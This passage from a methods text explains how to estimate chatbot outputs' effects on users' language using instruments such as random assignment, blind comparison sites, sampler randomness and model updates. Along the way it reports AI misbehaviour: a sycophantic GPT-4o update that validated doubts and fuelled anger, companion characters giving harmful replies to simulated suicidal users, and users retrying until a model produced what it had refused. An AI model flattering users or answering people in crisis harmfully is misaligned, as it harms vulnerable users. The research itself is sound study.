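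In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, 59% of the Discord members who gave an age under 18 said they had created at least one character. A creator who writes a bully and then talks to it has chosen κ personally, so a study should leave out conversations between creators and their own characters. It also can't use private characters, because they have no other users from whom to calculate a record.

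### Moods that change the choice

Subtracting each user's own average, as Morrier and colleagues did for players, removes the effect of a stable taste for hostile characters but not the effect of a passing mood. Passing moods were also the problem with same-party teammates. People often switch characters because they want something different. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes young users who might seek comfort from a character one day, write a story with one the next, and explore an identity on another. A user who picks the bully after a bad day may swear more that evening regardless of what the bully writes.

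In the worked example, suppose 3 of the 4 points of baseline difference come from stable differences between people and 1 point comes from mood. Subtracting user averages removes the 3 points. The difference in outcomes is then 1 point from exposure and 1 point from mood, so the estimate is 2/0.20 = 10 points, still twice the true effect.

Researchers could try to measure users' mood and control for it. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 people spend a week chatting with characters they preferred, and collected 2,142 mood reports. But they requested a report after each five minutes of conversation, up to three times a day. By then the character might already have changed the user's mood, so controlling for the reported mood could remove part of the effect. Researchers would need to ask about mood before the user picks a character.

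### The parallel with lenient judges and examiners

Economists often build instruments from the records of decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, and some patent examiners grant more patents. If cases are assigned at random, a decision-maker's *leniency*, meaning how often he or she grants the treatment in other cases, can serve as the instrument for whether a case receives the treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the conditions this requires, using 32,514 first-time patent applications by American start-ups. The table compares their setting with characters that users choose.

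| Condition | Patent examiners | Chosen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Within a technology group and year, assignment is effectively random | Users read descriptions and pick |
| Record measures the decision-maker | Examiners in a group receive a similar mix of applications | Each character attracts its own users |
| Exclusion | Examiners mainly decide whether to grant the patent | Characters write everything the user reads |
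| Monotonicity | Examiners may rank applications differently | Characters may turn hostile over different things |

In the patent office, random assignment solves the problems in the first two rows. It prevents strong applicants from seeking out lenient examiners and gives every examiner similar applicants, so differences in examiners' records reflect the examiners. This holds only within a technology group. If the analysis did not control for technology group, an examiner who handles an easy kind of application would look lenient, just as a character with abusive users looks abusive.

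Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues check independence by testing whether examiner leniency is related to traits the start-ups already had, such as earlier venture funding. They found no statistically significant relationship in seven of eight tests. The same test for characters would check whether a character's record with other users is related to the language its users wrote before they met it. The instrument in the worked example would fail this test badly.

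The monotonicity condition can be weaker when there are many decision-makers. It is enough that, for each user, the characters that would expose that user to toxic language have more toxic records, on average, than those that would not. A jealous boyfriend character that is hostile only when users mention their friends does not necessarily invalidate the design. Researchers can also send the same messages to any number of characters and see whether the ranking changes, whereas they can't have two patent examiners decide the same application independently.

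*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) shows why such a check is worthwhile. The researchers had the same simulated users in suicidal crisis talk to three Character.AI characters (Bully, Friend and Therapist) and to Replika. When the simulated user was planning suicide, 70% to 100% of conversations with each of the four contained at least five harmful passages. For two of the simulated users, the figure was 100% with all four. A character's name may therefore be a poor predictor of exposure in the most serious conversations, and there is no first stage where every character behaves alike.

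Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also describe a test that would expose the worked example. With a valid instrument, the compliers are unexposed with the mild character and exposed with the hostile one, so the mild character must have more users who received no hostile reply but still wrote hostile messages. In the example, such people make up 1.8% of the mild character's users (0.90 × 2%) and 4.2% of the hostile character's (0.70 × 6%). Dividing the difference by the first stage gives the compliers' implied rate of hostile writing without exposure:

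(0.018 − 0.042) / 0.20 = −0.12

A rate of minus 12% is impossible, so at least one condition has failed. But the test detects only large violations. If the hostile character's users had a baseline rate of 2.5% instead of 6%, the implied rate would be 0.25%, which is possible, and the estimate would still be 7.5 points instead of 5.

Even judge leniency designs do not always meet the conditions. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, applied a more powerful test to existing data on judges' decisions and rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. The design is harder to justify for chatbot characters because users choose them, whereas there is good reason to believe that defendants do not choose their judge.

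### Four possible repairs

Each of these changes to the character-record design solves a real problem, but only random assignment gives the right answer in the worked example.

| Repair | Problem removed | Main problem left | Estimate (truth: 5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score characters on fixed prompts | Clientele in the record | Users still choose hostile characters | 25 |
| Use only earlier data | The user's influence on later conversations | Users choose by reputation | 25 |
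| Control for past language | The measured part of stable taste | Mood and unmeasured taste | 15, if half the gap remains |
| Use only randomly assigned characters | Choice of character | Characters differ in other ways | 5 |

*Fixed-prompt scoring* means sending every character the same messages and using the share of toxic replies as the instrument. Other users' prompts then can't affect the score. In the formula above, w becomes 1, which fully solves the clientele problem if users' choices are unrelated to κ but doesn't help if they are related. With only two characters, any score that distinguishes them gives the same estimate, because rescaling an instrument changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The worked example therefore still gives 25 points.

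The prompts need to resemble ordinary conversation. Wei and colleagues used deliberately difficult questions and started a new chat for each one, whereas a companion's hostility may appear only after an hour of role-play. They also gave different characters different lists of questions. With 50 questions and an unsafe rate near 65%, a character's score has a standard error of about 7 points. This random error weakens the first stage but doesn't bias the estimate in large samples. Scoring characters on fixed prompts may also show that the first stage mostly reflected differences between their users. If users ask for most of the toxic replies they receive, characters will differ much less on fixed prompts than in the logs, and any remaining flaw in the instrument will bias the estimate more.

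Using only earlier data prevents the user under study from influencing the record. This matters if a model learns from its conversations, if a creator rewrites a character after complaints, or if other people copy a user's prompts from Discord. But a character's earlier behaviour also gives it a reputation, and users may choose it because of that reputation.

Controlling for past language works only as well as past language measures a user's tendency. Toxic messages are rare, so a few weeks of history is a noisy measure. If the control removes only half of the 4-point gap, the estimate is (1 + 2)/0.20 = 15 points. The control would have to remove 95% of the gap to bring the estimate within one point of the truth. It may also remove too much, because the past language of someone who has talked to the same bully for months may already include the bully's influence.

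If users were assigned at random, both characters' users would have the same baseline rate. If that rate were 4%, the outcomes would be 5.5% and 4.5%, and the estimate would be 5 points. The record could even come from conversations with earlier users who chose the character. It would then partly reflect those users and might predict new users' exposure less well, but it can't be related to the traits of new users who were assigned at random.

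### When users take what the platform offers

Without full random assignment, a character's record with other users is most defensible as an instrument when users have little say in which character they meet. A platform may open with a default character, or show a list in which most people pick something near the top. Wei and colleagues describe default listings on the platforms they studied, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI emails its users to introduce new characters.

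The instrument should then be the fixed-prompt score of the character the platform *offered*, whether or not the user accepted it. If it were the score of the character the user ended up with, it would again depend on the user's choice, because people who dislike the hostile default will switch to another character.

Suppose the platform offers the hostile character to some new users and the mild one to others, and 40% of each group accept. The rest choose as they would have without the offer, with the same results in both groups. Exposure differs by 20 points among those who accept, so it differs by 8 points overall (0.40 × 0.20). If a hostile reply has a 5-point effect, users' language differs by 0.4 points, and 0.4/0.08 again gives 5. But the first stage is smaller, so any baseline difference between the groups causes a larger error. If their baseline rates differ by just 0.1 points, the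 estimate is wrong by 1.25 points.

For the instrument to work, the platform's reason for offering one character instead of another must be unrelated to how the user would write. A recommendation system that learns from past chats fails this condition because it offers bullying characters to people who liked such characters before. Ranking by popularity is also doubtful. Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than others on 13 of the 16 platforms in Wei and colleagues' study, and a character may rise in the list because a community started using it that week. A list that rotates on a fixed schedule is more promising, provided the people who join on Friday night resemble those who join on Monday morning, or the researcher compares people who joined at similar times.

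Most of the platforms also ask new users which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide adult content, and the answers determine which characters appear in the list. Researchers should compare only users who gave the same answers, much as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare applications within a technology group.

The compliers in this design are people who accept the character they are offered and would have received less hostility from a different one. Someone who searches for "Toxic Girlfriend" is not a complier. The estimate could help a company decide which character to show new users first, but it would reveal little about how hostile characters affect the people who seek them out.

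## Instruments that come from chance or from the platform

Users don't control everything about the answers they receive. A company may assign them to one version of a chatbot, a comparison site may pick the models for them, and an update can change the chatbot for millions of people at once. Each reply also depends partly on chance. Any of these could provide an instrument that doesn't depend on a user's taste for hostility or flattery.

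### Assignment in an experiment or product test

When a company randomly assigns users to versions of a chatbot, independence holds, as in the earlier coin-flip example. The assignment is an instrument for the sycophancy or hostility that users actually receive, and it applies to every turn of every conversation until the test ends.

Companies already run such tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but if it kept the conversations, it could still score the replies for sycophancy and compare what users with and without the update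 wrote afterwards. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of users, which puts the exclusion restriction in doubt. The intention-to-treat effect on users' language would still be valid.

A long test can make up for a small difference between versions. Suppose that 2% of the first version's replies and 1% of the second's are hostile, and that each reply is independent of the rest. After one reply, exposure differs by 1 percentage point. After 50 replies, 63.6% of the first version's users and 39.5% of the second's have received at least one hostile reply, so the first stage is 24 points. However, this yes-or-no measure misses the extra hostile replies received by people who would get at least one on either version. Counting hostile replies avoids this problem. After 50 replies, the average is 1.0 per user on the first version and 0.5 on the second.

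Fresh and Shin suggest using a policy that strongly favours messages in a particular tone, so that exposure depends less on who the user is. This strengthens the first stage and makes the compliers a more varied group. For instance, even the therapist in their example would receive insults from a chatbot instructed to insult everyone.

In one ChatGPT trial, random assignment changed the chatbot's language without an obvious change in the users'. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, asked people to use specially configured accounts for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. AI classifiers then searched both sides of 31,857 conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names from the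 chatbot or expressions of affection from the user. The engaging voice produced more of these cues than the distant voice, but its users did not show the same pattern. The text chatbot produced even more than the engaging voice, so a researcher who assumed the engaging voice was the most emotional version would have gotten the direction of the first stage wrong when comparing those two.

The share of messages checked by the classifiers may have differed between groups. Individual messages were checked only in conversations that an earlier classifier, run on both the user's and the chatbot's messages, had marked as emotionally relevant. An affectionate chatbot could therefore cause more of its users' messages to be checked. That would tend to create a false effect on users, so it can't easily explain why the study found none. With roughly 330 people per version, the study could still have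 missed a small effect.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. If people who wanted warmth were more likely to quit when assigned the distant voice, those who remained in that group would be less affectionate than those who remained in the engaging-voice group, even if neither voice affected anyone. An instrumental-variable analysis should include everyone who was assigned a voice and use an outcome that can also be measured for people who quit.

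Participants in the voice groups could also use text, but the analysis should keep them in their randomly assigned groups, whichever they used.

### Blind comparison sites

On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a user can get answers to a prompt from two anonymous models that the site picks at random. The user learns the models' names only after voting for the better answer. If some models flatter more than others, the random selection is an instrument for the flattery a user receives. These sites may also let users choose a model by name, but those conversations have the same problem as chosen characters.

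The odds of drawing each model may change, for instance if the site shows new models more often, and a new model may attract different visitors in its first week. Researchers should therefore compare only conversations that began while the odds were the same. They should also use only each user's first draw, since someone who dislikes a pair of models can start again and get another. The assignment lasts from the first pair of answers until the user votes or starts over, which may be only a turn or two.

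Users see both answers before they write again, so their next message may be a reaction to either answer or to the difference between them. Flattery may be easier to notice beside a blunt answer. If so, comparing flattering-and-blunt pairs with blunt-and-blunt pairs would estimate the effect of flattery that users recognize, which is rare in ordinary chats. It is better to compare conversations in which the site happened to draw two flattering models with those in which it drew two blunt ones. If the flattering models flatter 60% of the time and the blunt ones 20%, users see an average of 1.2 flattering answers in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Dividing the difference in language between the two groups by 0.8, the difference in flattering answers, gives the effect per flattering answer.

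People on these sites also know they are judging the models. They may type trick questions or try to provoke a model, and what they write next may be part of the test.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in a more controlled experiment. The researchers had 530 paid participants from 52 countries talk to four anonymous models side by side about four topics, and randomised the models' positions on the screen. Two of the models had received extra training on people's preferences. Participants preferred these two, and the extra training also made them more sycophantic. The researchers told participants to talk to each model long enough to form an opinion.

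Every participant used all four models, so no group received only the sycophantic ones. A researcher could compare what the same person wrote to each model, but flattery from one may change how the person writes to the others, which would hide part of the flattery's effect. Participants also chose which model to write to first and how many turns to take with it. Only the opening answers, which all four models gave to the same prompt, were beyond their control.

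In the earlier study that supplied the training data, people rated answers from up to four models and then continued with the one they rated highest, so they chose their own exposure from the second turn onwards. The model they continued with therefore could not serve as an instrument, but the set of models they first saw could if the study drew it at random.

### Chance in the model's own replies

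A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program called a *sampler* picks a word at random using those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and this variation is called *sampler randomness*. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the sampler picks less likely words.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate whether users carry on after a chatbot refuses a request. The data are 354,127 conversations with 15 models, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from WildChat, which was collected on a free chatbot site that ran OpenAI's models. An AI judge recorded whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because refusals occur on those prompts.

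Ten conversations with one version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, began with exactly the same request for an episode of a cartoon in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. Exact repeats like these are too rare to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also compared prompts with similar meanings. For each prompt, machine-learning models predicted the probability of a refusal, e, and the probability that the user would continue if the chatbot answered, m. With Y equal to 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect on the people who were refused is

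[sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of (Y − m) × e/(1 − e)] / number refused

The first sum compares refused users with the prediction. The second corrects the prediction by checking it against answered users, with most weight on those whose prompts were likely to be refused. In one of the nine refused cartoon requests, m was 0.293 and the user left, which adds −0.293 to the total. The user whose request was answered also left, with m at 0.371 and e at 0.497, which adds 0.371 × 0.497/0.503 = +0.367. Together, these two conversations give no sign that the refusal drove anyone away.

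Kireyev analysed each model separately in each set of conversations. Of the 19 resulting combinations, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest reduction, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the reductions for two later versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points. For one of these later versions, short refusals reduced the share by 16.6 points and long refusals by 9.6 points.

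The raw comparison would have been badly misleading for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the chatbot answers.

Of the 13 estimates, only the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo looked clearly above zero. Its users seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, but the 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include zero (−5.9 to 22.2) because many of the conversations came from the same people. Kireyev traced the result to users who kept trying to get what the model had refused. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which made the model generate another reply that often contained what it had just refused to write. Of the messages with any text, 78% repeated the request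 or pushed harder. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points.

These retries matter for a study of language because a user who resends an abusive request after a refusal produces another toxic message, even though the refusal has not made that person more abusive. An empty message has no language to measure. A refused user may also open a new chat and ask again, which RAW counts as not continuing.

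#### Why RAW is not an instrumental-variable study

RAW has no separate variable Z. The sampler's draw would be one, but the logs don't record it. Kireyev instead treats the refusal as random among prompts with the same content and risk score. This adjusts for measured differences, and it fails if prompts that the software classifies the same way differ in a way that affects both the model and the user.

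Some matched prompts still differ. In one pair, the first prompt asked the chatbot to "say something bad" while cursing at neighbours, and the second asked it to "say something harmful" while destroying somebody's house. Kireyev also warns that the software may miss phrases people use to get round a model's restrictions. For six of the 13 combinations, an unmeasured difference of this kind would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the matched estimate.

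The two collections also differ in how well they isolate chance. Almost all WildChat conversations ran at the same temperature, while LMSYS users could change the temperature and the logs don't show who did. The LMSYS users in the study also chose their models themselves, which does not bias comparisons within a model but means each result applies only to the kind of person who chose that model.

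#### Toxic and flattering replies

Kireyev suggests that researchers could also use the method to study other features of a reply, such as length or hedging. A researcher could apply it to toxic or flattering replies and use the user's next message as the outcome. Matching similar prompts works best for the first reply, because longer conversations rarely have a close match. It also works poorly if the chatbot stores information about its users, since two people who type the same prompt then don't give the model the same input.

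A chatbot company could avoid matching altogether by running the model again on exactly the same input, including its hidden instructions and any memory of the user. This is a proposed design, which Kireyev did not use. Let D be 1 if the reply that the user received was toxic, and let D′ be 1 if a second reply, which nobody sees, is toxic. For a given input, both have the same probability p of being toxic. The difference D − D′ therefore averages zero whatever the user's mood or tastes, which makes it as good as random. Using it as the instrument Z in the covariance formula gives

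β = average of Y(D − D′) / average of D(D − D′)

The denominator is the first stage, which equals p(1 − p) for a given input. If the effect varies, the inputs for which a toxic reply was about as likely as not get the most weight. No input gets a negative weight, so defiers are not a concern. The instrument covers one reply at a time, but the company could repeat the calculation at every turn. The exclusion restriction still has to be justified, because two replies to the same prompt will usually differ in more than toxicity.

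The formula also shows why usable variation may be scarce. If a reply is almost certain to be harmless or almost certain to be toxic, p(1 − p) is close to zero. Toxic language probably fits this pattern, since, as Schneider and colleagues found, chatbots rarely write it uninvited. Here is an invented set of a million replies:

| Type of prompt | Replies | Chance of a toxic reply | Toxic replies | Replies × p(1 − p) |
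|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 989 |
| Demands toxicity | 8,000 | 95% | 7,600 | 380 |
| Hints at it | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 420 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 9,190 | 1,789 |

If an experiment gave a random half of users a toxic reply, p(1 − p) would be 0.25 for everyone. The million replies therefore contain as much information as an experiment with about 7,200 users (1,789/0.25). If 4% of users' next messages are toxic, the smallest effect the company could reliably detect is about 1.3 percentage points, even if it re-ran every prompt often enough to know p exactly. Most of the toxic replies come from prompts in which users demanded them, but those prompts supply only about a fifth of the information.

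The same difficulty appeared in RAW. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that few similar prompts had received an answer, so its estimate was too imprecise for the main results. A character that is always cruel would cause the same problem.

Flattery seems to vary more. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 posts about personal disputes in which Reddit readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and submitted each post three times to the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek apps. An AI judge checked every reply for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of the situation. Its verdict was the same for all three replies in 75.8% of cases. The result was the same all three times in 91.4% of cases on a separate test of whether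 a model sided with whichever party described the dispute.

These figures give a rough estimate of the usable variation. The chance that three independent replies don't all get the same label is 3p(1 − p). With disagreement in 24.2% of cases, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.08, which is a third of the maximum and about 45 times the average in the invented example. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary conversations, where a model has fewer occasions to take sides. Some of the disagreement may also come from the AI judge labelling borderline replies inconsistently. Even so, sampler randomness looks much more promising for studying sycophancy than for studying toxic language.

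### Updates, rollbacks and outages

A chatbot update changes the outputs many users receive, on a date they did not choose. The update is not randomised, so the researcher has to argue that users would otherwise have written the same way before and after it. The change affects every turn until the next update.

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

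The update was in full effect only from Friday to Sunday. People may write about different things at weekends, so comparing those days with the weekdays on either side would be misleading. The previous weekend is also a poor comparison because it was Easter.

A comparison group can help with such problems. Researchers could take people who mainly used GPT-4o in ChatGPT before the update and people who mainly used another model there, then calculate

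β = (change in Y among GPT-4o users − change in Y among the others) / (change in D among GPT-4o users − change in D among the others)

Suppose the share of sycophantic replies rises from 40% to 60% for GPT-4o users after the update and stays at 40% for other users. The share of users' messages that contain self-justifying wording rises from 10.0% to 11.5% among GPT-4o users and from 10.0% to 10.5% among the others. The estimate is (1.5 − 0.5)/20 = 0.05, meaning that a sycophantic reply makes a user's message 5 percentage points more likely to contain such wording. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' language would have changed by the same amount without the update, and if the update affected that language only through sycophancy.

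#### Publicity and switching

News about an update can itself change users' language. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after widespread reports of excessive flattery. People who had heard about it may have typed absurd ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them, or told it to stop flattering them. If publicity raised self-justifying wording among GPT-4o users by another half point in the example above, the estimate would be 7.5 points instead of 5.

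The start of the update is therefore more useful than its end. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it, so most users in the first hours had no reason to behave differently. During the two-day rollout, some people had the new version and others did not. If OpenAI chose the order at random, its records of who had which version would provide a much better instrument than the date, though only for those two days.

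The withdrawal was staggered too, so free and paying users had different versions for a few hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users would get it later that day. But OpenAI had already changed the hidden instructions on Sunday night and believed this had removed much of the harm, so the first stage in those hours was probably small. The publicity was also near its height.

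After an update, users who find the new version too gushing may move to a competitor, while those who like it may use it more. Researchers should therefore group people by the model they used before the update, even if they later switch. Users who had already given ChatGPT standing instructions to be blunt may have received little extra flattery, in which case they are not compliers.

#### Versions that change without notice

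A model's name is not a reliable record of what users received. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 14 opening prompts about conspiracy theories, delusions and fringe science, with another AI model playing the user for 20 turns. They compared their October 2025 results with those the test's creator had obtained in August. In August, a version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior, such as reinforcing delusions or flattering the user, as good behavior, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name. GPT-4o hardly changed.

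Each model had only 14 conversations on each occasion, and the users were simulated, but a tenfold difference in each direction is too large to ignore. A study that treated "GPT-5" as a single condition from August to October would have mixed two very different exposures.

Both of those tests used the API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API than in the app.

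Klem and Peters tested the difference on a larger set of 57,000 responses. The table shows the share of their results that were sycophantic, pooled across the three kinds of sycophancy described above and the test of siding with either party.

| Model | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

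DeepSeek's reversal came from the test of siding with either party, where its rate was 43.0% in the app and 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters could not tell which app features caused the differences.

The first stage has to be measured in the app that people used, on the dates when they used it, and preferably from the replies they received. Measuring it through the API is cheaper but can reverse the sign of the estimate. For example, an experiment might randomly assign people to the ChatGPT or DeepSeek app and find that self-justifying wording is 1 percentage point more common among the ChatGPT users. In the apps, ChatGPT is 21.1 points more sycophantic than DeepSeek, so the estimated effect would be 1/21.1, or about 0.05 percentage points per point of sycophancy. Through the API, ChatGPT is 4.7 points *less* sycophantic, so the estimate would be about −0.21 percentage points per point.

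#### Outages

An outage cuts off all of a chatbot's output, so it is an instrument for whether people use the chatbot, not for a particular kind of output, such as hostile, flattering or useful replies. Researchers can't observe language in the chat while the service is down, so they need messages that the same people write elsewhere. Those messages may change simply because the chatbot is no longer drafting them. Outages may also be more likely when demand is high, and some users will turn to another chatbot until the service returns.

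The table compares the four sources of variation.

| Source | What is random | What to hold constant | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment or product test | The version each user gets | The test and its assignment odds | Every turn until the test ends | People drop out or switch |
| Blind comparison site | The models that answer | The odds of the draw | Until the user votes or starts again | Users see two answers and know they are judging |
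| Sampler randomness | Which possible reply the model writes | The model, its settings and its full input | One reply | Toxicity is rarely in doubt |
| Update, rollback or outage | Nothing by design, though the timing may be unrelated to users' language | Day, time and the model used beforehand | Until the next change or until service returns | Publicity, switching and unannounced changes |

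## When the instrument changes more than the harmful content

Random assignment makes two groups of users alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that their chatbots differ in only one way. A different model or system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot) may make replies more hostile, but it will usually also change their length, vocabulary, accuracy and warmth, how often the chatbot refuses requests, and how fast it answers. As with the slow chatbot earlier, the exclusion restriction fails if any of these other differences affects how people write.

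Let F be one of these other features, and δ its effect on users' language. The model becomes Y = α + βD + δF + ε, and the instrumental estimate is

estimate = β + δ × (difference in F between the chatbots) / (difference in exposure)

The second term is zero only if the chatbots have the same F or F has no effect on users' language. Each additional feature adds another such term.

Researchers who try to change one feature often change several. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content, and trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, and the gap was wider when users stated a false belief. Their replies were also shorter, averaging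 734 characters instead of 877. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. An earlier version of the article, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that merely instructing two of the models to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently. A study that used either method as an instrument for warmth would therefore mix the effects of warmth with those of errors and agreement.

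### A curt chatbot

In the coin-flip example, 30% of chatbot A's users and 10% of chatbot B's receive a hostile reply, and each exposure raises the chance of writing hostile messages by 5 points. Suppose A also has a curt style, and that curtness alone raises the share of its users who write hostile messages by 0.4 points. The estimate becomes

(1.0 + 0.4) / 0.20 = 7 points

Now suppose the exposure rates are 12% and 10%. Hostile replies then account for only 0.1 points of the difference in users' language, but A is as curt as before:

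(0.1 + 0.4) / 0.02 = 25 points

The same flaw adds 2 points to the first estimate and 20 to the second. The worst instrument is therefore a pair of chatbots that differ greatly in style but hardly in hostility. Two successive models from one company could easily be such a pair, since both will rarely write anything toxic.

### The same words, shown differently

Even the way an answer appears on the screen can affect what people do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models, compare the answers and can vote for one. To save money, the site began storing answers to opening prompts in March 2026. If a model had recently answered the same prompt, a random draw decided whether the next visitor saw a fresh answer, which appeared as the model produced it, or a replay of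 a stored one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually too, but a server fault cut the pauses short, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

Visitors strongly preferred the answers they had watched appear. For the same prompt, a replayed answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely than a fresh one to win a vote that wasn't a tie (standard error 4.4). The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better, if anything.

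Differences in wording don't explain the result. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both as fresh answers and as replays. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed (shown as the model wrote it) and 29% when replayed. Voters were also 7 points more likely to tag the same text as incorrect when it was a replay, and 23 points less likely to tag it as complete. Tagging was optional, so the tags may reflect how people justified a choice rather than what they believed.

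Most visitors didn't vote, so the effect across all conversations was much smaller. A replay took 1.5 points off the 11.2% share of conversations that an answer won and added 2.3 points to the 11.0% share that it lost. It had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked a second question.

Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. When a company's servers are busy, its models answer slowly regardless of who is asking. Chen and colleagues measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and that amount of text. Their instrument was the leave-one-out average of this delay, taken over the same model's answers to other visitors on the same day. In 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question. The instrumental estimate is that doubling the wait lowers this share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to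 about 2.8. The ordinary regression gives 1.3 points, and most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Slower answers had no detectable effect on votes.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, comparing models that people used in the same hour. Congestion delays again made users less likely to send another message. Each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the wait lowered the probability by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of 39.2%. This result came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and later models, the estimate was an increase of 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

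The congestion instrument also has exclusion problems. On busy days, models that show their reasoning wrote less of it, and a blocked server may have slowed the whole website as well as the answers. The estimate was the same without controls for the length of the answer and the reasoning, which is reassuring about the shorter reasoning but doesn't address the possible website slowdown.

Chen and colleagues' study shows that delivery alone can change what people do. It measured votes and follow-up questions, not users' language, so it doesn't show that delivery changes how people write. Companies may change delivery without meaning to. For example, a company might randomly give half its users a filter that holds back each reply until a program has checked it for toxicity. Those users would see fewer toxic replies, but they would also wait longer and then see the whole answer at once.

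Slow answers could bias an estimate by making people write less. Take the original example, without the curt style, and suppose A is so slow that its users send 8% fewer messages. Hostile messages are rare, so the share of users who write at least one also falls by about 8%, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The estimate drops from 5 points to 3.4, even though each message is as likely to be hostile as before.

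### Separating hostility from style

A company that can randomise users to more than two versions can estimate the effect of hostility and the effect of curtness in the same analysis. Suppose it adds chatbot C, which is as curt as A but less hostile.

| Chatbot | Style | Users who receive a hostile reply | Users who write hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curt | 30% | 4.40% |
| B | Ordinary | 10% | 3.00% |
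| C | Curt | 15% | 3.65% |

With γ as the effect of a curt style, in percentage points, the two comparisons with B give

A and B: 0.20β + γ = 1.40

C and B: 0.05β + γ = 0.65

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.15β = 0.75, so β is 5 points and γ is 0.40. Two-stage least squares does the same calculation when the researcher includes both features as exposures and uses assignment to A and assignment to C as separate instruments.

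The versions must mix the features in different proportions. If C gave hostile replies to 20% of users and were curt half the time, the second equation would be half of the first, and the researcher could not separate the two effects. Each additional feature needs at least one more version. The method also assumes the researcher has measured every feature that matters and that the effects add up. If people respond differently to the features, those who would become hostile after an insult from A may not be those who are sensitive to C's curtness, and each estimate can then include part of the other feature's effect.

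Another remedy is to rewrite answers so that only one feature varies. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did part of this. All its chatbots had the same instructions on tone, format and conversational style, and a second call to the model removed any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. But the sycophantic chatbot still recommended more self-focused and less prosocial actions than the neutral one. The second call may also have made the neutral chatbot slower.

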